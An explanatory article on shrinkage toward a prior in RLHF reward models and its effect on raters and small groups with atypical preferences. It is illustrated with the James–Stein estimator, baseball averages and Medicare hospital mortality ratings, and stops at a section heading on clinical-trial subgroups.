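# Shrinkage toward a prior in reward models and its effect on atypical preferences

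## What is shrinkage, and why would a reward model use it?

Shrinkage is a statistical technique for estimating many similar quantities at once. The statistician starts with an estimate based on each quantity's own data, then moves it part of the way toward a common value, usually the group average. For example, a hospital with a remarkable record over a few dozen operations gets an estimate closer to that of the average hospital. Across all the hospitals, the adjusted estimates are usually more accurate, because extreme results from small samples are partly luck.

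Developers of AI systems have a similar problem with people's preferences. To train a chatbot, they often use a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer it. The reward model learns from raters, who score answers or choose between them. Raters disagree and each supplies few judgments, so the developer has to decide how much to rely on one person's judgments and how much on what people in general prefer. Relying more on general preferences tends to lower total error, but it can understate how much a person or small group really differs from the average.

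### From human judgments to a trained model

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, sample two or more answers to a prompt, and ask a rater which is better. They fit a reward model to many such judgments, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high reward. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula and because, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

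The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the comparisons to the scores. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Then

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The difference m is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater picks the first answer, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. For each comparison, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, and training lowers the average loss. Because the loss depends only on margins, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it.

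Raters can also give scores. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had participants place each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100. Scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer, and researchers can turn them into rankings but cannot turn rankings into scores. But scores are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 85. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings, and have even reduced preferences marked on an eight-point scale to a choice of one answer over the other.

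Once the reward model exists, a reinforcement learning algorithm has the language model generate answers, scores them, and changes the language model to raise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Without that penalty, the language model can exploit mistakes in the reward model and produce odd text that scores well. The penalty is also one of several places where training pulls the result toward a prior. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula and a similar β.

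### Why one rater's data are thin

PRISM has unusually rich information about individual raters, but each person contributed little. Kirk and colleagues asked each of the 1,500 participants to hold six conversations with language models, and the average was a little over five. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. It produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. Ratings given after the opening turn of a conversation carry less information, because both answers then came from the same language model, so they resembled each other and their scores were closer together. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two raters seldom judged the same answer, and a difference between their average scores may partly reflect what they asked about.

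Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, considered PRISM too small to model individual raters effectively. Most other datasets are worse for this purpose. The gaps that Kirk and colleagues list in existing data include missing information about raters, such as identifiers that link one person's judgments together. Without those identifiers, nobody can estimate an individual's preferences. Preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, and a developer who wants to cover many topics has little reason to spend that money on hundreds of judgments from the same person.

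Some evidence suggests that a short record of a person's ratings can add little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to models without knowing which was which. A model adapted to each participant's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's ratings together. This could be because there was too little data on each participant, or because participants mostly want the same things from a chatbot.

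### Full pooling, no pooling and partial pooling

Under full pooling, the developer trains one reward model on all the judgments and ignores who made them. This is the standard method. Dong and colleagues describe developers settling disagreements by majority vote or a similar rule before training. If the developer keeps the individual votes instead, the reward model fits the split. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer one answer and 30 the other. The best-fitting reward margin is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which reproduces the 70% exactly but does not describe any individual rater if each holds a firm view.

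No pooling means training a separate reward model for each rater on that rater's judgments alone. This would be ideal with enough data per person, but with 46 ratings, much of what the model learns is noise.

Partial pooling lies between these extremes, estimating each rater's preferences from both that rater's data and everyone else's. One method in the comparison by Dong and colleagues trains a single network on a weighted sum of two losses, one that accounts for who the user is and one that treats the user as generic. The developer chooses one weighting for all users, whereas statistical shrinkage sets the weight for each rater according to how much data that rater has supplied.

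Partial pooling involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. If we collected new ratings from the same person many times and made a new estimate each time, variance would measure how much the estimates scatter, and bias would be the gap between their average and the person's true value. Expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A rater's own average has no bias, but its variance is large when ratings are few. The population average has hardly any variance because it is based on thousands of ratings, but as an estimate for one rater, its bias is the full difference between the population average and that rater's true value.

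### The formula

For a rater's average score, partial pooling takes this form:

estimate = ω × own average + (1 − ω) × μ

ω = τ² / (τ² + V), with V = σ² / n

Here μ is the shrinkage target, the value the estimates move toward, and n is the number of ratings from this rater. A single rating varies around the rater's true average with variance σ², and the sampling variance V is the noise left in an average of n ratings. The between-rater variance τ² measures how much true averages differ between people. The own-data weight ω is near 1 when people differ a lot and the noise is small, and near 0 when the noise is much larger than the differences. If the true averages follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the noise is also normal, Bayes' rule gives exactly this estimate, and no other estimate has a lower expected squared error over that population.

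Take a scale from 0 to 100 with μ = 60, τ² = 100 and σ² = 500, and a rater whose own average is 80. The estimate depends on how many ratings stand behind the 80:

| Ratings (n) | Sampling variance (V) | Own-data weight (ω) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.17 | 63.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 76 |
| 45 | 11.1 | 0.90 | 78 |
| 144 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 79.3 |

The prior acts here like σ²/τ² = 5 extra ratings of 60. With five real ratings averaging 80, the overall average is 70. With forty-five real ratings averaging 80, it is 78.

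An estimate of 70 is reasonable for someone who averaged 80 over five ratings. If a researcher collected thousands of such people from this population, some would be truly generous raters, but more would be moderately generous raters who happened to like what they saw. The whole group's true averages would centre on 70.

For raters with five ratings each, the rater's own average has an expected squared error of 100, all of it variance. Using 60 for everyone also gives 100, all of it squared bias averaged over raters. The shrunken estimate gives 50, with 25 from variance and 25 from squared bias. With 45 ratings each, the errors are 11.1 for the own average, 100 for the common value and 10 for the shrunken estimate, so shrinkage helps much less. These figures are averages over the population. For a single rater, the bias is 1 − ω times the deviation d, the distance between that rater's true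 value and μ, so it is largest for the most unusual people.

Notation varies between texts, and two of them define B in opposite ways. Efron, in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, writes M for the target, A for the between-rater variance and B for the weight on a rater's own data. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, also write A and B, but their B is V/(V + A), the weight on the target. A B of 0.9 therefore means light shrinkage in Efron and heavy shrinkage in Morris and Lysy. Both texts use μ with a subscript for the true values, and machine-learning papers often write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.

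*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to reward models, using ω, τ² and V as above. It leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a straight line for each rater that converts the model's reward into the score that person would give. The slope measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to a better answer, and the offset measures how generous the rater is overall. Estimates of both are noisy when a rater has given few ratings, and the number per rater in the PRISM data Raj uses ranges from 6 to 144. The method therefore shrinks each rater's slope and offset toward the population values, with a separate ω for each.

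### Stein's result and empirical Bayes

The formula so far relies on a belief about the population, but in the mid-1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can help even without one. Suppose someone has to estimate three or more averages, each from its own normal data with the same known amount of noise. Stein proved that shrinking the sample averages can give a lower total expected squared error than reporting them unchanged, whatever the true averages are. In 1961 he and his student Willard James published a specific rule that does this. If the target is the average of the data instead of a value fixed in advance, the result needs at least four quantities. Efron takes the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each in 1970 and uses them to predict the rest of the season. The shrunken averages had 28% of the total squared error of the raw ones.

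In practice Raj doesn't know μ and τ², so he uses empirical Bayes to estimate them from the same population of raters. He estimates μ by averaging the individual estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Raters' averages vary both because people differ and because ratings are noisy, so their variance should be about τ² + V. Raj therefore estimates τ² by subtracting V from the observed variance. If averages over five ratings have a variance of 200 across raters, and noise accounts for 100 of it, the estimate of τ² is 100. When the subtraction gives a negative number, Raj sets τ² to zero, which makes every ω zero and results in full pooling.

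Morris and Lysy apply shrinkage to ten New York hospitals, using an index of each hospital's success in heart bypass surgery in 1992. The index is scaled so that the state average is about 0 and the sampling variance is 1. The squares of the ten indices add up to 11.62, barely more than the 10 or so expected if all the hospitals were equally good. The James–Stein rule therefore puts a weight of only 0.312 on each hospital's own figure, which lowers the best hospital's estimate from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total expected squared error falls from 10 to about 4.5.

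Raters are a harder case than these hospitals because some give many more ratings than others, so their noise is unequal. Morris and Lysy explain that when noise is very unequal, a rule that must lower total error for every possible set of true values shrinks the noisy estimates less than the accurate ones, which is backwards. The formula for ω shrinks the noisy ones more. It relies on the assumption that raters' true values come from a common distribution, and it lowers error only on average over that distribution.

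Even with equal noise, Stein's guarantee covers only the total error, so some estimates may get worse as long as improvements in others more than make up for them. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would agree to trade one hospital's errors against another's at equal weight. A reward model that shrinks makes the same kind of trade among people who usually haven't been asked, increasing the error for some of them while lowering the total.

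## When does shrinkage make an estimate worse for the person it describes?

Whether shrinkage helps a particular person depends on that person's true value. We can see how by holding the true value fixed and averaging only over the noise in the ratings.

The shrunken estimate then has two sources of error. It keeps a fraction ω of the noise in the person's own average, which adds ω²V to the expected squared error. The bias of (1 − ω)d adds its square:

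expected squared error = ω²V + (1 − ω)²d²

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the same formula summed over many values. Without shrinkage, ω is 1 and the error is V, however unusual the person is. Shrinkage therefore increases the expected error when

(1 − ω)²d² > (1 − ω²)V.

Dividing by (1 − ω)² gives d² > V(1 + ω)/(1 − ω). Substituting ω = τ²/(τ² + V) then reduces the condition to

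d² > V + 2τ².

The average value of d² over the population is τ², so a typical person is well inside the limit. Anyone within about 1.4 standard deviations (τ) of the target gains from shrinkage, no matter how much data they supply. Beyond the limit, the loss can grow without bound if ω is fixed. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) derives the corresponding result for estimates of several quantities per person. The error of the shrunken estimate rises in proportion to the squared distance from the group average, while the error of the person's own average stays constant.

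### How many people lose, and how much

This example uses the same 100-point scale as before, with μ = 60, τ² = 100 and σ² = 500, and a rater whose true average is 80, so d = 20. The first four columns below describe this rater. The last two give the distance from 60 beyond which shrinkage increases a rater's error, and the share of raters beyond that distance if true averages are normally distributed.

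| Ratings (n) | Average shrunken estimate | Error without shrinkage | Error with shrinkage | Break-even distance | Share of raters beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 | 500 | 292 | 26.5 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 70 | 100 | 125 | 17.3 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 76 | 25 | 32 | 15.0 | 13.4% |
| 45 | 78 | 11.1 | 13 | 14.5 | 14.6% |
| 144 | 79.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 15.4% |

The share of people whose estimates shrinkage makes worse equals the probability that a standard normal variable lies further from zero than √(2 + V/τ²), so it depends only on the ratio of V to τ². The share approaches 16% as V approaches 0, and it is 8% when V equals τ² and 1.4% when V is four times τ².

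So the raters with the least data have the most biased estimates, yet shrinkage is least likely to increase their error, because their own averages are so noisy. In this example, an average based on a single rating is typically off by about 22 points, so an estimate with a bias of 17 points and little noise is still an improvement. As ratings accumulate, the rater's own average becomes much more accurate, and even a small bias can make the shrunken estimate worse than that average.

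The share of people who get a worse estimate is a poor guide to how much worse it is, though. With 144 ratings, shrinkage raises the expected error for more than 15% of raters, but for a rater 20 points from the target, the expected error rises only from 3.5 to 3.7. The largest relative increase in the table, 28%, comes at 20 ratings, where the shrunken estimate is still noticeably biased and the rater's own average is already fairly accurate.

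These shares also assume that the normal prior is correct. Suppose that 90% of raters have a true average of 56.7 and the other 10% have a true average of 90. The population mean is still 60 and the between-rater variance is still 100, so a developer who relies on those two numbers would use the same ω as before. With five ratings each, the average error again falls from 100 to 50, but it falls to 28 for the majority and rises to 250 for every member of the minority. The people whose estimates get worse all belong to one group here, whereas in a normal population they are spread over both tails and may have nothing else in common.

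### Larger error and systematic bias

A person could object to a shrunken estimate because it is less accurate than their own data, or because it errs in a predictable direction. The rater with one rating and a true average of 80 has no grounds for the first objection, since shrinkage cuts the mean squared error from 500 to 292. But the rater has strong grounds for the second, since over repeated samples the estimate averages 63.3, which is 16.7 points too close to everyone else's average.

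For many purposes, only the first objection matters. If a developer needs one prediction, and overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, then squared bias is no worse than an equal amount of variance. An insurer may care only about accuracy across the whole portfolio. In *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, Efron (2019) simulates 1,500 true values in two clusters and finds that an empirical Bayes method cuts the average squared error by more than 40%. He suggests that an actuary setting next year's rates could use that gain even if one cluster were traffic accidents and the other flood damage, but he would not want to mix the two when drawing a conclusion about a single case.

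Bias becomes the main problem when someone averages the estimates. Suppose 100 raters all have a true average of 70 and have each given five ratings. Shrinkage halves the expected squared error of each rater's estimate, from 100 to 50. If a developer averages the unshrunken scores to learn what the raters think as a group, most of the noise cancels and the expected squared error is 1. If the developer averages the shrunken scores, most of the noise still cancels, but the bias remains. That average centres on 65 instead of 70, and its expected squared error is about 25.

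Shrinkage can also reverse the order of two people who have different amounts of data. A rater with a true average of 80 and five ratings gets an estimate of 70 on average, while one with a true average of 75 and 45 ratings gets 73.5, so the first rater is likely to be wrongly ranked below the second. Such reversals are often improvements. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, an infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to the rates expected from residents' ages. The city with the highest raw figure was 29% above expectation, but its data were very noisy, and shrinkage reduced the figure to 3.5%. The next city was 21% above expectation with far less noise, and its figure fell only to 19%. Efron and Morris calculate that the second city probably did have the higher rate. But if the first city really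 was the worst affected, a health ministry that relied on the shrunken estimates would have overlooked it.

When a reward model has to choose between two answers, as it often does, the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose that people on average favour answer A by a margin of 1, that margins vary between people with a variance of 1, and that one rater mildly prefers answer B, with a true margin of −0.5. If the noise in this rater's own estimate also has a variance of 1, then ω is 0.5. The squared deviation of 2.25 is below the break-even value of 3, so shrinkage lowers the estimate's expected squared error, from 1 to 0.81. But the shrunken margin averages +0.25. With normal noise, it favours the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 31% for the estimate from the rater's own data. A system that keeps using the same estimate will repeat the mistake each time the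 choice comes up.

### Ten simulated values

Efron's simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows that shrinkage can lower the total error while raising the error for one member of the group. He fixes ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00. He draws one noisy observation of each, with a noise variance of 1, and uses the James–Stein rule to shrink the observations toward 0. He repeats this 1,000 times and averages the squared errors.

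| True value | Error without shrinkage | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 1.89 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4.00 | 1.08 | 2.04 |
| All ten values | 10.12 | 8.13 |

Shrinkage reduces the error for all nine ordinary values, though by less the further they are from 0. Their combined error falls by 2.95, while the error for the tenth value rises by 0.96, leaving a net reduction of 1.99. The total error, which falls by a fifth, doesn't show that the tenth estimate got worse.

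The break-even rule correctly predicts which estimates shrinkage makes worse. The James–Stein rule puts a weight of roughly 0.77 on each observation in this set-up, which implies a break-even distance of about 2.8. The value at 1.89 is inside that distance and the one at 4.00 is outside it. However, the tenth value's error in the simulation is 2.04, larger than the 1.4 or so that the formula predicts for a fixed weight of 0.77. The error is larger because the James–Stein rule estimates the weight from the same ten observations. When the tenth observation happens to be low, the values look closer together, so the rule shrinks harder and pulls the estimate lower still. When it happens to be high, the rule shrinks less and leaves more of the noise in. As a result, the estimate of the unusual value is biased but does not get the usual reduction in variance.

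### Roberto Clemente's batting average

The best-known real example is the 1970 baseball data, where shrinkage removed 72% of the total squared error. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be unfavourable to Stein's method. Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45 attempts, an average of .400. The James–Stein rule lowered his estimate to .294, closer to the average of .265 for all 18 players. He hit .346 over his remaining 367 attempts.

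Efron (2010) named this the Clemente problem in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*. A low total error can hide poor results for people who really are unusual. Efron writes that Clemente "is learning too much from the experience of others". But the figures for individual players don't fit this account neatly.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
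| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

Clemente's own average was .054 too high and the shrunken estimate was .052 too low, so shrinkage did not increase his squared error. In their original analysis, Efron and Morris first transformed the averages to make the noise more equal. This gave Clemente an estimate of .290, which was off by slightly more than his own average.

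The break-even rule explains why. The noise variance of an average over 45 attempts is about 0.0043, and the own-data weight of 0.21 implies a between-player variance of about 0.0012. Shrinkage should therefore increase the expected error only for players whose true average is more than about .082 from the group's, which on the high side means above .347. Clemente's later average was .346, but that is also an estimate, with a standard error of about .025, so these data can't show whether his true average was above .347. Efron's argument that shrinkage moved Clemente's estimate too far relies on what baseball fans already knew about him from other seasons, which the shrinkage rule didn't use.

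The example does demonstrate the bias. If Clemente's true average was .346, the rule's estimates for him would have averaged about .282. His lucky start raised the estimate to .294. His observed average was just as far from the truth this time, but over another 45 attempts it could as easily have been too low.

Shrinkage can help an unusual player, as it did Thurman Munson. He hit .316 over the rest of the season, second-best in the group, but he had started with 8 hits in 45 attempts. That start made him look like a poor hitter, and moving his early average toward the group average halved the error. The shrunken estimate in the table is clearly worse for two players, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Neither was an unusually good or bad hitter, and their early averages happened to be close to their later ones.

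*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) shows that total squared error reveals little about how accurate a method is for individual players. If a forecaster ignored each player's record and predicted .265 for everyone, the total squared error would be only 13% higher than with shrinkage, and far lower than with the players' own averages. By this measure, a method that cannot distinguish Clemente from anyone else is nearly as good as one that tries to. Pericchi and Perez also find that the standard normal model's 80% prediction interval for Clemente does not contain .346. This is weak evidence against the model, since such an interval should miss one time in five. They attribute the problem to the normal prior, which moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the mean, and propose priors that make exceptional values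 more likely.

Nobody loses much if a forecast of a batting average is too low. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators, Efron (2010) asks readers to imagine that the 18 batting averages are instead cure rates for experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Shrinking the best drug's estimated cure rate from 40% to 29.4% then looks less attractive. Shrinkage would not change the ranking of the drugs, because each has the same amount of data, but it could mislead doctors comparing a drug with a treatment outside the group. If an existing treatment cured 32% of patients and the best new drug really cured 34.6%, doctors who trusted the 29.4% estimate would abandon the better drug.

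### Why Stein's theorem allows this

The formula behind Stein's theorem shows why it protects only the total. For N values with a noise variance of 1 and a target of 0, the total expected squared error of the James–Stein rule is

N − (N − 2)² × E[1/S],

where S is the sum of the squared observations and E denotes an expected value. Without shrinkage the total is N. With three or more values the subtracted term is always positive, so the total always falls. But the formula does not divide the saving among the values. Some can receive more than the whole of it while others lose, as in Efron's simulation.

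No method can guarantee an improvement on the sample average for each value separately. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that statisticians proved in 1951 that for a single normal mean, no estimator is at least as good as the sample average for every possible true value and better for some. An estimator that does better when the true value is near the shrinkage target must therefore do worse for some other true values. Even when several values are estimated together, shrinkage still does worse for some possible true values of each one.

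Unlike a rule with a fixed ω, the James–Stein rule limits the loss to any one value, because a very extreme observation makes the whole set look more spread out, which reduces the shrinkage. Efron and Morris put the largest possible error for one value at roughly N/4 times its error without shrinkage, and at 4.60 times for the 18 baseball players. The error is largest when all the other true values are at the target and one is about √N standard errors away. The limit rises as the population grows, because one unusual person among thousands hardly affects the estimated spread. In a large population, a bounded rating scale would keep anyone from being that far out, but the scale, rather than the rule, would then limit the loss.

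Vassend and his co-authors conclude that the choice of estimator depends partly on what someone wants. They imagine two people with identical data on three quantities. One wants the lowest total error and should shrink, while the other cares about each quantity individually and can reasonably use the unshrunk averages. If the true values are close enough together, shrinkage improves every estimate and the two people no longer disagree. Blanchard, Fermanian and Marienwald (2024), in *Estimation of Multiple Mean Vectors in High Dimension*, note that most earlier work analysed the error summed over all the quantities, whereas they analyse it for each one. In their formula, the bias in one person's estimate is the weighted average of the differences between everyone else's true value and that person's. The bias is therefore small when the estimate borrows from many similar people and large when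 it borrows from many people who all differ in the same direction.

The choice of target also affects which estimates get worse. Stein's guarantee holds for any target fixed in advance. Had Efron used 4 instead of 0 in his simulation, the total expected error would still have fallen, though by less, and the estimate of the tenth value would have improved. Vassend and colleagues likewise note that shrinking toward zero and shrinking toward the group average both lower the total expected error but can make different individual estimates worse.

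## Why do small groups fare worst?

The bias of a shrunken estimate is (1 − ω)d, where ω is the weight on the group's own data and d is the group's deviation from the target μ. Small groups tend to have a low ω because they supply few ratings, and a large d because μ is usually an average over everyone, which a small group hardly moves.

A group's share of the population matters even when everyone supplies the same amount of data. Suppose two groups' true averages are 20 points apart on the 100-point scale, everyone has given five ratings, and ω is 0.5.

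| Minority's share of raters | Target's distance from minority | Target's distance from majority | Bias for minority | Bias for majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5% | 19 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The biases cancel when averaged over the whole population. If the minority is 5% of the population, its estimates are off by 9.5 points in one direction and the majority's are off by half a point in the other. A developer who checks only the average of all the estimates will therefore miss both errors.

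The bias grows if the minority's members also give fewer ratings. With one rating each instead of five, ω falls to 0.17, and the bias for a 5% minority rises from 9.5 points to about 16. Raj's precision-weighted μ also gives these raters less influence on the target.

### When size is linked to the true value

The formula for ω uses the number of ratings only as a measure of noise. It assumes that the true averages of people with five ratings follow the same distribution as those of people with a hundred. If so, people with little data are as likely to lie above the target as below it, and their biases cancel out. But if people with little data tend to differ from everyone else in the same direction, their biases add up. This could happen if, say, raters who dislike most answers give up early.

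Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 raters share a true average of 80, that μ is 60, and that each of the 1,000 gives five ratings. The model's estimates for these raters average 70, which is 10 points too low, even though their combined ratings are enough to estimate the shared value precisely. The average of all 5,000 ratings has a sampling variance of 500/5,000, or 0.1, and so a standard error of about 0.3 points, which means the shared value is almost certainly close to 80.

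Averaging the 1,000 shrunken estimates doesn't remove the error, as with the 100 raters in the earlier example. The average centres on 70 with a standard error of 0.16 points, half that of the raw average, so it looks more precise than the raw average even though the raw average is the right one. Recruiting more people who agree with the group would hardly help either, as long as the group remained a small share of the population, because ω depends on how many ratings each person gives, not on how many people agree.

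The model can use the 1,000 raters' agreement only if it has information that connects them. If its data include a characteristic they share, it can replace the single μ with a target that depends on that characteristic. With a target of 80 for this group, the same ω of 0.5 gives estimates that average 80.

### Medicare's Hospital Compare

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Its Hospital Compare website gave patients information about each hospital's death rate after a heart attack. George, Ročková and colleagues re-examined the method behind this information in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2017), using Medicare records of 377,615 heart-attack cases at 4,289 hospitals from July 2009 to December 2011. Each hospital had between 1 and 2,782 cases, with a median of 79.

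Hospital Compare used a random-effects model, which is a form of partial pooling:

log-odds that a patient dies within 30 days = hospital effect + patient risk

Patient risk is a weighted sum of age, earlier heart attacks and other conditions. The model assumes that hospital effects follow one normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², whatever the hospital's size. Fitting the model therefore shrinks every hospital's estimated effect toward μ, and the smallest hospitals' estimates almost all the way. Raw death rates were higher at small hospitals, but in the fitted model sicker patients accounted for nearly all of the excess, and the estimated effects of the small hospitals were about average.

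Health researchers had reason to doubt this. Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, studied Medicare claims for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and found lower mortality for all three at hospitals that treated more patients. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, used data on 208,157 heart-attack patients to compare the Hospital Compare model's adjusted death rates with those from an ordinary logistic regression. They concluded that the model underestimated how poorly low-volume hospitals typically performed.

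George and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong to assign average risk to small hospitals. They fitted it to the first two years of data and tested its predictions on the last six months. The fifth of hospitals with the fewest cases consisted of 747 hospitals that had each treated at most 23 heart-attack patients in three years. These hospitals treated 1,302 patients in the test period, fewer than two each on average, so almost no single hospital's record could be enough to show that its prediction was wrong. Across all 747 hospitals, the model predicted about 301 deaths, but 369 patients died. If patients' outcomes were independent, chance would typically move such a total by only about 15.

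The researchers also used 27 recorded characteristics to match each of these patients to five similar patients at the 753 busiest hospitals. They then compared death rates in the two matched groups with the rates each model predicted.

Their simplest revision changed only the target:

target for a hospital = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volume + 1)

Volume is the hospital's number of heart-attack cases over three years. The estimate of γ₁ was −0.106 (95% interval −0.116 to −0.096), so a tenfold increase in volume lowers the target odds of death by about 22%. The original model is the special case in which γ₁ is zero, so the fit could have produced the same target for every hospital if volume didn't matter. A fuller version allowed the target to vary nonlinearly with volume and to depend on staffing levels and the hospital's ability to perform certain heart procedures.

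| | Deaths at small hospitals | Deaths among matched patients at large hospitals | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 |
| Predicted, single target | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| Predicted, simple volume target | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 |
| Predicted, fuller version | 29.6% | 21.0% | 8.6 |

The single target missed most of the difference between small and large hospitals, as it was too low for small ones and too high for large ones. Over the whole test period, the simple volume target made the actual outcomes about 900 billion times more probable than the single target did. That factor is so large partly because it multiplies small improvements over more than 50,000 patients, but it leaves little doubt that the volume target predicts better.

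Under the single target, patients using the website would see all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume rated as average. Under the fuller version, they would see 906 of them rated as having high mortality and none as having low. George and colleagues also found that true quality varied more among small hospitals than among large ones. Using a single τ² for all hospitals therefore tends to give too little weight to small hospitals' own data, in addition to the problem of shrinking them toward the wrong target.

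### The dispute over volume-based targets

Both sides of this dispute accepted shrinkage. A hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), a committee of statisticians advising the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considered it extremely unlikely that any hospital's true rate was below 5% or above 25%. They did not reject either side outright, but they set out the case for keeping one target.

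Part of that case concerned the agency's mandate, which is to compare each hospital's deaths with the number expected nationally for the same kinds of patients. Everyone agreed that making the expected number depend on hospital size would defeat this purpose, because a ratio of 1 would then mean only that a hospital was typical for its size, and patients could not see that small hospitals did worse as a group. A shrinkage target affects only how the agency steadies a hospital's own noisy figure. Some thought that separate targets also ran against the mandate, but Ash and colleagues describe models that change the target while keeping the national comparison.

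Their other concerns were about volume itself. A volume-based target would pull the estimate for a good small hospital toward those of poor ones. Low volume can be a result of poor care as well as a cause, if patients avoid hospitals with bad records. Small hospitals may also treat patients who are sicker in ways that billing data don't capture, in which case the new target would penalize the hospitals for having sicker patients. Ash and colleagues took no position on volume and asked for more study. They made it a top priority to evaluate targets based on hospital characteristics. They preferred characteristics such as the number of beds, which doesn't depend on how many patients chose the hospital for a particular condition.

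The critics mainly reply that shrinking every hospital toward a single target also makes an assumption about small hospitals, and that the data contradict it. George and colleagues don't claim that low volume causes deaths. An accurate prediction helps a patient choose a hospital whether volume is a cause, a result or only a marker of something else. George and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the number of beds instead of volume and again found much higher mortality at small hospitals.

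The concern about unrecorded illness is harder to answer. Before matching, patients at the small hospitals averaged 84 years old, compared with 78 at the large ones, and were twice as likely to have a history of pneumonia. Patients whose records differ this much may well also differ in ways that weren't recorded. George and colleagues acknowledge that the matched comparison relies on the same records as the model, so both could be wrong in the same way. Their check shows that the single-target model misstates death rates, but not that small hospitals gave worse care.

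George and colleagues also concede that a good small hospital may have too few patients for its own results to outweigh the poor results of its peers. In the bias formula, the volume-based target reduces d for most small hospitals but increases it for the few that perform like large ones. Similarly, if a rater in the group of 1,000 had a true average of 60, a target of 80 would raise that rater's estimate to 70. George and colleagues suggest reporting the uncertainty of each estimate and looking for further characteristics that distinguish good small hospitals from the rest.

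*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the choice of target matters in practice, using data on 115,084 Medicare patients who had an aortic heart valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. At hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, patients as a group died at 1.90 times the rate expected from their condition, but with a single target the median hospital's estimated ratio was 1.02. With volume-based targets, the median estimates no longer differed significantly from the groups' actual ratios. This is weaker evidence than the heart-attack test because the researchers compared the models on the same patients they had used to fit them.

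Glance and colleagues then converted both sets of estimates into ratings of one to five stars. The two ratings differed for 29% of hospitals with fewer than 25 cases. Of the 93 hospitals in that group with three stars under the single target, 56 dropped to one or two under the other estimates. The ratings differed for only 8% to 11% of larger hospitals. CMS doesn't publish results for hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, so Glance and colleagues conclude that its method causes little distortion in the published ratings. This seems too generous, because stars are a coarse measure. At hospitals with 25 to 49 cases, the actual ratio was 1.37 but the median estimate was 0.98. CMS uses such ratios to decide payments as well as to inform patients.

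### Subgroups in clinical trials

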